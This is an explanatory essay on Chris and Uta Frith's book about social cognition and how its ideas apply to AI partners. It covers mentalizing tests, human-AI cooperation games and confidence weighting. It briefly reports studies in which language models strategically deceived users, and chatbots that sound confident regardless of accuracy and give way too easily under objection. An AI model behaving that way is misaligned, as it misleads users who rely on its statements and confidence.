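# Chris and Uta Frith's "What Makes Us Social?" and AI social partners

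## The book and its model of the social mind

*What Makes Us Social?* is a book by the psychologists Chris Frith and Uta Frith about the brain processes that let people learn from, predict, compete with and cooperate with one another. MIT Press published it in September 2023, in print and as a free open-access text. It focuses on humans, seen alongside other social animals, and belongs to social cognitive neuroscience, a field the Friths helped to found. People now also talk to AI systems, take advice from them and work with them, and it is an open question how much of the Friths' account applies to these systems.

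Uta Frith, a developmental psychologist at University College London, has studied autism since the 1960s. She was the first to propose that autistic people have difficulty with mentalizing (also called theory of mind), which means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself or others to explain and predict behaviour. Her husband Chris Frith, a neuropsychologist at the same university, studied schizophrenia and helped pioneer brain imaging. He found that people with schizophrenia are sometimes poorly aware of their own actions and thoughts, and so attribute them to an outside source. As Costandi recounts in *Uta and Chris Frith* (2014), their research began to converge in 1992. Both conditions involve social difficulties, and the couple suggested that the brain has a dedicated system for social cognition that malfunctions differently in each.

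The book began as lectures. In 2014 the Friths won the Jean Nicod Prize, which goes to philosophers of mind and philosophically minded cognitive scientists. Winners give four lectures and must then turn them into a book, according to the couple's website, Frithmind. The Friths gave two lectures each at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris that November. They planned seven chapters but ended up with twenty because the field kept growing, according to *What makes us social and what does it tell us about mental disorders?* (Frith and Frith, 2024). That article is the Friths' own short statement of their model, and the account here relies on it.

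The book opens with a chapter on what social cognition is. The first part, on cooperation, covers the benefits of company: learning from others, mirroring, shared emotion and joint action. The second part, on competition, covers predicting behaviour, group loyalties, reputation, trust and mentalizing, and ends with a chapter on "the dark side". The third part, on computation, is a single chapter of about 25 pages. The last part, on culture, is the longest, with chapters on consciousness, group decisions, communication and teaching. The book ends with an epilogue on the pandemic.

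The Friths place mentalizing under competition because anyone who can work out what others believe can also use deception to try to change those beliefs for their own advantage. In the 2024 article they call mentalizing "the dark heart of social cognition".

### Three worlds

A creature that lives among others has to predict what they will do next. In *What Autism Taught Us About Our Social Nature*, Frith and Frith (2025) propose that this problem takes a different form in each of three "worlds": objects, agents and ideas. The worlds form a hierarchy, and each has its own difficulties and solutions.

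In *What makes us social?*, Uta Frith (2024) gives an everyday example of the third of these worlds. She explains that John took an umbrella when he went out because he believed it was raining and did not want to get wet, not because it was raining. With a little stretching, the example can cover the other two worlds as well.

The rain, the umbrella and the wet front step are objects. They obey the laws of physics in the same way for everybody, so anyone who knows how wet stone behaves can predict what will happen on the step. Other people are useful even with objects, because we can learn that the step is slippery by watching a neighbour slip instead of slipping ourselves. The Friths call this vicarious social learning. Nearly all animals do it, and it spares them mistakes that could be fatal.

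John himself is harder to predict. An onlooker can't use physics to work out which way he will turn at the gate, but can work it out from his goal. If he is heading for the bus stop, he will take the direct route, go round any roadworks, and go straight again once the roadworks have gone. Infants already expect goal-directed movement like this. Chris Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds watched a small ball jump repeatedly over an obstacle to reach a large ball. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants showed surprise if the small ball kept jumping, but not if it went straight to the large one. Agents are harder to predict than objects because their preferences differ. John's bus may be no use to the person behind him, so copying what others approach and avoid is no longer a safe rule.

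Now suppose the sky is clear, but John takes the umbrella because he heard a garden sprinkler against the window and thought it was raining. An onlooker could predict this only from John's belief, which nobody can see, and not from the weather or his wish to reach the bus stop. His belief can be false, as it is here, and other people can change it by talking to him, whether to correct him or to mislead him. John may also be forming beliefs about the onlooker at the same time, including beliefs about what the onlooker thinks of him, which could lead to an endless regress of models of models. Chris Frith and the neuroscientist Karl Friston have suggested that two people can avoid this regress if they already share the same model, because neither then has to build a separate model of the other's.

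### Who lives in the world of ideas

In the 2024 article, Frith and Frith describe the world of ideas as "probably only inhabited by humans". They make the remark in an evolutionary comparison between humans and other animals. They do not mention machines in the passage, so anyone who cites it as a verdict on chatbots is making an inference that the Friths did not make there.

Even among animals, the border is less sharp than the phrase suggests. *Mechanisms of social cognition*, an earlier review (Frith and Frith, 2012), separates implicit mentalizing, which is automatic and unconscious, from explicit mentalizing, which is conscious and which people can report to one another. The Friths credit the implicit kind to infants under a year old and to some nonhuman species. They think only the explicit kind may be uniquely human. Uta Frith's 2024 essay fits with this, since it describes mentalizing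 as "rather rare in the animal kingdom", not absent. She pictures the social mind as a house with bonding and other neurochemical processes in the basement, empathy and imitation on the ground floor, mentalizing one floor up, and the world of ideas at the top.

The Friths therefore limit human uniqueness mostly to conscious reflection and the ability to share it. They are more confident about the sharing, writing that humans are "certainly the only creatures who can talk to each other" about inner experience.

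### The processing hierarchy

The three worlds classify what a social creature has to predict. The Friths describe the machinery that does the predicting as a hierarchy of processing loops. Their diagram has two levels, unconscious below and conscious above, though they say there are likely many more. Humans share the lower loops with all other social animals, while the upper ones may exist only in humans.

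Each level has a mechanism that does some work and a monitor that checks how the work is going. If a low-level process produces an action with an unexpected result, the monitor sends an alarm signal up to the next level, which sends back a command, such as to slow down. None of this requires consciousness. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014), co-authored by Chris Frith, cites evidence that people slow down after errors they do not know they have made.

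The Friths call this monitoring and control of one's own mental processes metacognition. It occurs at every level of the hierarchy and becomes explicit when a person can put it into words, as in "I'm not sure". In their example, someone turns an internal check into a social one by asking a companion, "Do you hear a strange buzzing noise or is it just in my head?" The companion's answer enters at the top of the hierarchy, and its effects can reach the lowest levels, as when a parent's instruction about crossing the road becomes a habit.

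If the unconscious levels monitor themselves so well, why is there a conscious one? Animals can do a lot without it. Shea and colleagues review experiments in which monkeys, rats and pigeons decline a difficult choice, or seek more information, when a human observer would call them uncertain. They argue that the conscious level helps people act together. The learning processes in one person's head can use any information there about how reliable a perception is, but they have no access to the same information in someone else's head, so two people who have to act together must each broadcast it. In their example, explicit metacognition lets one hunter tell another that his fix on the rabbit is pretty reliable at the moment.

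The Friths offer more than one version of this hypothesis. The modest version is that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate. They support it with findings that pairs make better perceptual judgements when they tell each other how confident they are. The bolder version is that explicit metacognition evolved for this purpose. Better performance today is weak evidence for that, since a capacity can be useful for something it did not evolve to do.

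The top of the hierarchy is also the basis for the book's main message, which the Friths put as "almost all cognition is social cognition". If the highest level of control in each brain is open to other people, and control runs downwards, then other people influence processes that look entirely private. There is some evidence of this even at low levels. Chris Frith cites a finding that observers become more sensitive at detecting an object when they believe someone else is looking at it too. Still, "almost all" is generous. On the Friths' own account the lower loops can function independently, and the claim holds best if "social" also covers whatever other people have shaped in the past.

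### Priors, prediction errors and precision

The terms for the signals that pass between levels come from the theory that the brain works by forming expectations and correcting them. A prior is what a system expects before new evidence arrives. A prediction error is the difference between what the system expected and what happened, which the system uses to learn. Precision is the estimated reliability of a signal or belief, and it sets how much weight that signal or belief gets.

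The Friths explain precision with a burglar alarm. If a moth can easily set the alarm off, people learn to ignore it. The same example can illustrate the other two terms, with the householder's expectation that no burglar will come as the prior and the alarm ringing as a prediction error. Whether the householder should get up depends on the alarm's precision, meaning how reliable it is.

In the simplest textbook case the arithmetic is short:

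new estimate = prior + weight × prediction error

where the weight is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the prior. (Statisticians define precision as one divided by the variance, so a noisy signal has low precision.) Say John expects his bus in ten minutes and the display at the stop shows four. The prediction error is minus six minutes. If he trusts the display exactly as much as his own expectation, the weight is one half and he now expects the bus in seven minutes. If the display is three times as precise, the weight is three quarters and his estimate drops to five and a half. If the display is usually wrong, he stays close to ten.

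Precision matters at both ends of the hierarchy. At the bottom, it concerns the senses. When people combine sight and touch, the brain unconsciously gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Shea and colleagues suggest how neurons might carry information about reliability. If a population of cells in the visual cortex represents the length of a line by its average firing rate, the spread of rates shows how closely the cells' responses match, and the brain can use this to decide how much weight to give the perception.

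At the top, precision concerns the strength of conscious beliefs. The Friths give a joking example from their own field, the popular claim that "free energy" (a central quantity in Friston's theory) is the key to how the brain works. They admit that their belief in this claim suffers from their lack of precision about what the concept means. In *Consciousness, (meta)cognition, and culture* (2023), Chris Frith argues that high-level beliefs are about complex, abstract things of which any one person has little direct experience. Estimates of these beliefs' precision are therefore uncertain and easy to shift, and people rely on others to tell them how confident to be.

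A person can deal with a prediction error by correcting the belief or by acting to change the world until it matches the expectation. Chris Frith gave the two equal importance in the first of his two Paris lectures, whose abstract the Institut Jean Nicod published. Someone who expects to be dry and feels rain can revise the expectation or put up an umbrella.

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) attacks this whole approach to the brain, arguing that its equations have never quite mapped onto biology. The criticism applies more to the Friths' computational vocabulary than to the three worlds, because the difference between predicting a goal and predicting a belief does not depend on which calculation the brain performs.

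The same vocabulary explains why the publisher's description of *What Makes Us Social?* places its computational framework "at the intersection of psychology and artificial intelligence", a phrase that could mislead readers who come to the book from AI. According to the description, the Friths apply the framework to empathy, trust, group identity and reputation management, which are all features of human social life. They use computational models to explain people, not to explain how AI systems work or what those systems understand. They have long taken this approach. In their career memoir, *Scenes from a Marriage*, they name information processing, computers and brain imaging as the revolutions that changed their thinking and ended behaviourism's dominance in experimental psychology.

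Chris Frith's 2025 paper has a good example of the borrowing. He takes up the consciousness researcher Hakwan Lau's suggestion that the brain may check whether a perception is real in roughly the way a generative adversarial network learns to produce convincing faces. In such a network, a generator makes fake faces, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the competition improves the fakes. In Lau's version, one region of an infant's brain represents a rabbit while another, probably in the prefrontal cortex, judges whether the representation is reliable enough to count as a real rabbit. Frith adds that the network can learn only because someone has supplied it with a collection of genuine faces, and he compares that collection to a carer who tells the child what is real.

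## Mentalizing with human and machine partners

Mentalizing, or attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others, is narrower than the everyday idea of being good at reading people. People have several other ways of predicting one another, most of which require no idea of what the other person thinks or wants.

The simplest way to predict what someone will do is from their habits. A neighbour who has watched John leave for the bus at eight every morning can expect him to leave at eight tomorrow. In their 2012 review, Frith and Frith suggest that this kind of knowledge may depend on ordinary association learning, which need not be conscious. They describe a study of stone-paper-scissors in which a tiny eyebrow movement could reveal that the opponent was about to choose stone. Players learned to exploit such cues even when they did not know which cue had helped them.

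A neighbour who considers John's goals can also predict that he will walk round the roadworks, but must assume that he knows they are there. Through shared emotion, a rhesus monkey that sees another monkey react fearfully to a snake soon fears snakes too, without having to work out what the other monkey thinks about them.

None of these methods works well when someone is wrong about the world. Frith and Frith (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Social Interaction*, sum up the principle as "belief trumps reality" and call understanding a false belief the "acid test" of mentalizing. The belief has to be false because, if Sally correctly believes that her marble is in the basket, anyone who knows where the marble is can predict where she will look without considering her belief.

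### The false-belief test

The best-known version of the test comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The child passes by pointing to the basket, where Sally still believes the marble is, rather than to the box, where it really is.

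The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at first. A child who gets both right has followed the story and remembers it, so a mistake about Sally must have some other cause.

The researchers expected autistic children to find the test hard partly because these children rarely play pretend. Alan Leslie had proposed that pretending and understanding beliefs depend on the same ability, and Uta Frith has since credited him with the idea that theory of mind first appears in pretence. The team compared three groups. Mental age here means the age at which an average child would get the same score on an ability test.

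| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | assumed to match age | 23 (85%) |

General ability cannot explain the gap, because the autistic children had the highest mental ages. Memory cannot explain it either, because every child in the study answered both control questions correctly. In the second trial, the 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to the experimenter's pocket, where the marble was, so they weren't guessing.

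The natural interpretation of a pass is that the child kept their own knowledge apart from Sally's and used hers to predict what she will do. But a child could also pass by using the rule that people look for things where they left them, which gives the right answer without any reference to Sally's mind. Failure is also ambiguous. Strickland and Jacob point out in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that three-year-olds may fail because they can't keep their own knowledge out of the answer, or because they misunderstand what the experimenter wants to know.

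The Friths have argued that people can pass false-belief tests in more than one way. In the 2001 article, they write that the few autistic people who come to understand false beliefs, often as teenagers or adults, seem to do it by complex inference. This inference can mislead them, so they might conclude, for example, that someone who told an untruth was joking because everyone laughed.

### Is mentalizing taught?

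Most children pass the verbal false-belief test between the ages of about four and six. But infants under two already look at scenes in ways that suggest they register another person's false belief. Chris Frith takes this as evidence of implicit mentalizing.

Adults seem to do something similar. Frith and Frith review an experiment in which people reported how many dots they could see on the walls of a drawn room. They were slower when an avatar in the room could not see all the dots, although its view had nothing to do with the task. A second mental task did not stop this interference, but people then found it harder to switch deliberately between their own view and the avatar's.

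Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith built on the distinction between implicit and explicit mentalizing in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014). They proposed that infants are born with the mechanisms for the implicit kind, while children learn the explicit kind from other people, much as they learn to read. Part of the brain's visual cortex specialises in written words, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, so a skill can have a dedicated brain area without being inborn. The evidence that children learn explicit mentalizing from others comes from studies of how adults talk to them about wanting, thinking and knowing. In her reply to Strickland and Jacob, Heyes says that adults explain mental words in conversation and introduce children to easier mental states before harder ones, though they don't see themselves as giving lessons.

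Chris Frith's reply adds evidence from Japan, where children pass explicit mentalizing tests later than Western children. When researchers asked Japanese children why someone had looked for his chocolate in the wrong place, they tended to mention where the chocolate was or what he had promised, not what he thought. They showed no delay on a version where they only had to point to what he would do. Frith concludes that we use implicit mentalizing to predict what someone will do from moment to moment, and explicit mentalizing to explain and justify actions in terms our culture accepts.

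Strickland and Jacob's main objection is that the proposal is circular. To learn from a teacher, a child must already grasp that the teacher means to tell them something, which is itself mentalizing. This objection is more damaging to Heyes than to Frith. Heyes doubts that infants mentalize at all and thinks more general processes explain their behaviour, so she has to argue that teaching can start before mentalizing does. She has since extended her view to "cognitive gadgets", mental mechanisms shaped by cultural evolution, among which she also counts imitation and language. In Frith's version, the child already has an implicit system to learn with. Frith still has to explain how a child gets from that system to talking about beliefs, especially if, as he maintains, the two run on separate mechanisms.

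### The competitive side

The Friths call their chapter on mentalizing "Mentalizing: The Competitive Heart of Social Cognition", and Anne's position in the Sally-Anne story shows why. Because Anne knows what Sally believes, she can keep the marble just by saying nothing. If Sally begins to suspect the box, Anne can tell her the marble is still in the basket. The Friths also credit crows and their relatives with implicit mentalizing, which the birds seem to use mainly to avoid sharing food.

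The "competitive heart" is a matter of emphasis, though. In their 2012 review, the Friths say that mentalizing also serves cooperation, illustrating this with a hunting game. Each player can catch a rabbit alone, but catching a stag, which is worth much more, takes both. It makes sense for me to go for the stag only if I believe you will, and you will only if you believe I will. A player who can judge how far the other follows this chain of reasoning does better.

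### Human and computer partners in the laboratory

Two experiments from groups that included Chris Frith compared human partners with computers. In one, *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002) scanned volunteers' brains while they played stone-paper-scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing a person in some rounds and a computer with a simple set of rules in others. Only the anterior paracingulate cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain, was more active when they thought they had a human opponent. The Friths had already identified this region as the one most consistently active in mentalizing tasks. The opponent's moves were actually random in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the players believed.

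The participants believed that the human opponent was both a person and a thinking player, and that the computer was neither. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) separated these two beliefs. They told 24 students that they would face four opponents: a professional player, a person who followed a script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a program that followed a script. Every move again came from a random generator, and none of the students doubted the story.

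Opponents that seemed to be thinking, whether human or computer, produced more activity across the network of brain regions that researchers associate with mentalizing. Human opponents produced more activity than computers in only two regions of that network, both on the right side. A computer can therefore prompt mentalizing if people think it is strategic, although whether the opponent is human still makes some difference. But activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking.

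The second experiment from Frith's circle was about partners that adapt. In *Frontal alpha oscillations distinguish leaders from followers* (2014), Konvalinka, Bauer and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from both members of a pair while they tapped their fingers in time. In one condition the two people adjusted to each other, and in the other they followed a computer metronome. Alpha and low beta rhythms, which tend to weaken over a brain area when it is busy, weakened more over motor and frontal areas when people tapped with each other. The frontal effect differed between the two partners and distinguished leaders from followers.

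The tapping experiment can't isolate the effect of adaptation, because a metronome differs from a human partner in two ways: it doesn't adjust, and nobody thinks it has a mind. The stone-paper-scissors experiments changed what people believed about their partner and kept its behaviour the same, whereas the tapping experiment changed both. Neither design includes a partner that people know is a machine and that adapts to them, which is the situation of anyone talking to a chatbot.

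Older findings suggest that adaptation has some effect by itself. Frith and Frith cite evidence that infants and adults tend to treat even a shapeless object as alive if it moves or makes noises in response to what they do. People also seemed to take the avatar's view into account in the dot experiment, even though the avatar was only a drawing. Heyes would explain this result without mentalizing. If these effects carry over to chatbots, people may respond to a chatbot as an agent whatever they say they believe about it.

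Harris (2024), in *The Neuroscience of Human and Artificial Intelligence Presence*, reviewed two decades of studies comparing responses to humans and AI, and found that people still behave differently towards the two. The differences in brain activity extended well beyond the social regions, and in some studies the AI produced the stronger response. Many of these experiments used AI as a non-human baseline for studying responses to people, so they are a limited guide to how people respond to AI partners that hold long conversations.

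### Language models on mentalizing tests

Researchers have also given machines tests of mentalizing. Heyes and Frith's proposal was about children, but it gives a reason to expect machines to have some success. If people pass on explicit mentalizing largely through talk, then a system that learns from huge amounts of text has access to much of the teaching material.

Claims that language models had acquired theory of mind drew wide attention in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Hieu Minh Nguyen surveyed the results in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. GPT-4 did about as well as children aged seven to ten on some tests, and about as well as adults on some standard tasks, including false belief and detecting irony.

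Some models also beat people on sixth-order questions. The order of a question is the number of mental states nested in it. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" has one, and "I think that you believe that she knows" has three. A sixth-order statement might be "John thinks that Mary hopes that Tom knows that Sally doubts that Anne believes that Peter wants the marble." Most people have to read that twice, but a model can refer back to the whole text as it answers, so part of its advantage may come from keeping track of who thinks what.

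It is also unclear how much such feats matter socially. The psychologist Robin Dunbar argues that human social sophistication depends on ever higher levels of this nesting, but *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on his work, calls the evidence for this weak. If the commentary is right, a top score on sixth-order questions is impressive, but people may seldom need the skill it measures.

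Nguyen also reports that most models did worse than people on harder benchmarks designed for AI, and that simple changes to familiar problems led them to make mistakes. One such change is to make Anne's box transparent. Sally can then see the marble when she comes back, so she will look in the box, but a model that has only learned the usual answer will still say the basket. These results come from models available by early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as limits on newer systems, which are much stronger.

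The more lasting objection is that a test made for four-year-olds may measure something else in a model. Unlike a young child, a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of the Sally-Anne test. Nguyen lists this kind of contamination among the main problems with current benchmarks. The test also works on children because they know where the marble is and find it hard to set that knowledge aside, which makes the wrong answer tempting. A model may not have this difficulty, in which case its correct answer is weaker evidence of mentalizing than a child's.

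One reply is to write better tests, using new stories that a model has not memorised and matched control stories that help to show the source of its errors. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a photograph of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief is in the false-belief task, but answering doesn't require reasoning about anyone's thoughts. If a model does well on photographs but badly on beliefs, its problem is specific to reasoning about minds. If it fails both, it may just be losing track of the story.

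Another reply is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read from a model's internal activity what each character in a story believes. Nguyen cites studies in which these probes worked, and in which shifting the activity in the direction a probe had found changed the model's answers about beliefs. These results are better evidence than a test score because they suggest that the model uses the information. However, even a very small model could represent the beliefs of an all-knowing observer, which only requires keeping track of what is true. Representing a character's false belief is harder.

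Human passes on mentalizing tests are also open to doubt. Chris Frith cites a study in which autistic adults did well on explicit false-belief tasks but did not look ahead to where a person with a false belief would go. If a correct answer doesn't show that a person mentalizes spontaneously, it can hardly show that a model does. But a model that reaches the answer by an unusual route may still have some grasp of beliefs.

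Part of the dispute is about what counts as theory of mind. Scientists and engineers still disagree on this, according to Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) in *ToM4AI 2026*, the next volume from the same workshop. At the workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests and argued that the core of theory of mind is knowing how a particular person's traits carry over from one situation to another. The Friths' 2012 review, by contrast, treats lasting traits as something people learn from past behaviour, and brings in mentalizing for states that change, such as what someone currently knows.

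An AI partner needs both, and it also needs to notice when it has misunderstood someone. In the 2026 volume, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, an AI agent that suggests contacts to students on an online master's course and has served over 11,000 users. Students often asked for corrections to what it had recorded about them. In the researchers' example, someone writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and the agent assumes they live in Seoul. Their remedy is a second layer that traces the mistake, corrects the record and explains the change to the user. A false-belief test would not have revealed the problem, since the only false belief in the example is, loosely speaking, the agent's own.

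Who is right about the tests may not matter much for deception. To deceive Sally, Anne only needs to predict what Sally will do if told that the marble is in the basket, and a system that can make such predictions can mislead people, however it makes them. Nguyen cites experiments in which language models under pressure strategically deceived their users, but he also notes that models had trouble with deception and persuasion when they played the board game Diplomacy against one another.

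## Reputation, cooperation and cultural learning

People who catch someone lying trust that person less, and they often warn others. If Anne and Sally play together again, Anne may lose more than she gains by keeping the marble, because doing so damages her reputation, which is what others believe about how she is likely to behave.

People learn someone's reputation by dealing with them or by hearing about them, and the Friths' concepts of priors and prediction errors apply to both. If Mary expects John to return what he borrows and he keeps her ladder, the prediction error lowers her opinion of him. A friend's story that John kept someone else's ladder lowers it too, without Mary losing anything herself. How much weight she should give the story depends on its precision, which is low if the friend has a grudge against John.

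### Generosity in front of an audience

Since others judge us in this way, we have a reason to behave better when someone is watching. Doing so for our reputation seems to require mentalizing, because we have to consider what the observer will think of us. Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, therefore expected autistic people to be less affected by an audience.

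Researchers asked autistic and non-autistic adults to accept or refuse a series of charitable donations. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, they then told participants that, because of a computer error, another person would have to watch and record their choices. With the observer present, non-autistic participants accepted more donations and decided faster, and those who had given least before changed the most. Autistic participants gave no more than before, and if anything slightly less.

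Izuma and colleagues also tested whether the autistic participants were simply ignoring the observer. Both groups did a dull attention task, pressing a button only when an X appeared on the screen, and both did better with someone watching. The observer therefore affected the autistic participants, but not their generosity, and the researchers concluded that autistic people lack the ability to take into account what others think of them.

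That conclusion may be too strong. In a follow-up, *Reputation management* (2013), 20 typical and 19 autistic adults gave money to a charity and to a person, both alone and in front of an observer. For half of the participants, the observer was also the recipient and could later give some back, so looking generous could earn them money. *Reputation management* concluded that autistic adults can manage their reputation but are less inclined to. A review, *Audience effects*, notes, however, that around 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to an audience.

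The Friths disagree about what lies behind generosity. Chris thinks people are basically altruistic, while Uta thinks they are basically selfish. The donation experiment gives some support to both views. People gave more in front of an observer, which looks like self-interest, but they also gave when nobody was watching, which does nothing for their reputation.

In their 2024 article, Frith and Frith attribute much of our fairness to culture and habit. Most people immediately feel uncomfortable when they see unfair behaviour, even towards someone else, and acting fairly becomes automatic. But new ideas can override this feeling. The Friths' examples are trickle-down economics and effective altruism (a movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and time). They describe both as designed to make great personal wealth seem fair. Many effective altruists would object, since those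 who advise earning a lot also advise giving much of it away.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

If generosity depends on caring what a partner thinks, people may be less generous to a machine. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans exploited cooperative AI agents much more readily than cooperative people, and called this "algorithm exploitation". To see whether this held elsewhere, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the same games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

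In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can choose 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

Each participant played one round for real money and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same role had. The table shows how many participants cooperated.

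| Game and role | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second players in the Trust game are the most informative because they already knew that their partner had trusted them, so fear of losing out can't explain why so few Americans returned an AI's trust. The Americans didn't think badly of the AI either, as 83% of the second players had predicted that it would cooperate.

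Karpus and colleagues had expected some exploitation of AI in Japan too, but the gap there between cooperation with people and with AI was small enough to be chance. Japanese players may still treat the two somewhat differently. When the researchers combined the second players with the Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with people and 61% with AI. The evidence is firmer that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. People in Japan who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

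Each pair in these games met only once and anonymously, so no reputation could form. Three quarters of American second players were still fair to a human stranger, which fits Chris Frith's view of people, or the Friths' shared view that fairness becomes a habit. The Americans mostly didn't extend this fairness to machines.

One inference from the games is that a reputation for cooperation, which attracts partners to a person, may attract exploiters to an AI, and someone else may be harmed as a result. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road beside a broken-down truck. A driver who expects the other car to slow down can push through. If the other car is driverless and always gives way, its passengers lose time. An AI that remembers its users could treat exploiters differently, as people do, but not if users can erase the record by starting a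 new conversation.

### When two heads are worse than one

Partners who want the same thing still have to decide whose judgement to follow. Bahrami and colleagues, including Chris Frith, studied this problem in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Two people briefly saw the same pair of displays, and each decided which display contained an odd item. When they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight were more accurate than their better member was alone, as long as they could talk, but pairs with very different eyesight were less accurate than their better member.

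One model explains both results. Each person has a noisy impression of what was on the screen, and less noise means higher sensitivity, s. People can't share the impression itself, but they can say how confident they are. In the model, confidence is the strength of the impression divided by the person's own noise. The pair adds the two confidences, giving them opposite signs if the two people disagree, and chooses the answer that matches the sign of the total.

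Adding the confidences combines the signals into s1 + s2. It also combines the noise, but independent errors partly cancel out, so two equal amounts of noise add up to √2 times one of them, not twice. The sensitivity of the pair is therefore:

s(pair) = (s1 + s2) / √2

If both people have a sensitivity of 1, the pair reaches 2/√2, or 1.41, which is better than either would do alone. If one has 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches 1.3/√2, or 0.92, and the stronger person would have done better alone. The pair does as well as the stronger person alone when the weaker person has about 41% of the stronger person's sensitivity.

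The loss arises because the pair treats both people's confidence as equally reliable, though someone with poor eyesight can feel and sound just as sure as someone with good eyesight. If the pair knew how good each person's eyes were and weighted their confidence accordingly, individual sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 would give a joint sensitivity of 1.04, slightly above that of the better person alone.

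Bahrami and colleagues studied people, so applying their model to advice from an AI is an inference. Suppose the person has a sensitivity of 1 and the AI, on this question, only 0.3. If the AI also exaggerates, so that each of its statements counts three times as much as in the basic model, the pair's sensitivity falls to (1 + 3 × 0.3)/√(1 + 9), or about 0.60. If the AI instead scales its confidence down to match its lower accuracy, the pair's sensitivity is 1.04. In this model, then, a weak adviser can help if its confidence matches its accuracy, but it does serious damage if it always sounds sure. An overconfident person can likewise spoil the advice of a more accurate AI.

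The damage can be greater still if the pair always adopts the more confident partner's answer. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* used this rule in an experiment where 28 people judged which way a field of dots was moving. Each person worked with four simulated partners, one at a time, and the partner could change from one trial to the next. A computer applied the rule, so people could influence the pair's decision only through the confidence they reported. An adviser that always claims near-certainty would then make every decision. If it is right 60% of the time, the pair is also right 60% of the time, even if the person alone would be right 80% of the time.

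Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, cite research showing that chatbots often sound confident whether or not they are right, yet give way too easily when a user objects. Much of that research is on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. People are easiest to sway when they are unsure. In two experiments in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, other people's confidence had the most influence on participants who had low confidence themselves, even though participants had no information about the others' accuracy.

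In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest that people treat a chatbot's fluency and coherence as signs of reliability, and so grow more confident without becoming better informed. They recommend asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument and checking important answers against an independent source. Their paper proposes research and does not test these remedies.

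### Learning from instruction

Advice can change what a person expects from then on, as well as settle a single decision. Frith and Frith illustrate this with an experiment in which a blue square on a screen comes before an unpleasant electric shock. People can learn the connection through experience. At first they don't expect a shock after the square, and each shock raises their expectation a little. If each shock closes a fifth of the remaining gap between expectation and certainty, the expectation is 20% after one shock, 36% after two and still only 89% after ten. But an experimenter can instead tell them that a shock will follow the blue square from now on. Their prior expectation then changes at once, before they have felt a shock.

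Instruction matters most when people have little experience to learn from. People get good at reaching for cups by doing it every day, but few meet the King often enough to learn by trial and error how to behave, so they consult an etiquette guide. Instruction like this lets people benefit from the experience of many others, which the Friths say culture stores as wisdom "or sometimes folly". They think deliberate teaching may be unique to humans and is central to how culture shapes people.

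The Friths argue that ideas people learn this way can be useful even if they are false. Psychoanalytic ideas such as the Oedipus conflict became common in fiction in the later twentieth century. In their view, when everyone shares a theory of why people act as they do, people start to live by it and find it easier to deal with one another.

This may also apply to chatbots, although the Friths do not make that connection in the article. People often ask a chatbot about things they have little experience of, such as a rare illness or an unfamiliar legal problem. In these cases, an instruction can change the learner's prior most, and the learner is least able to check the instruction.

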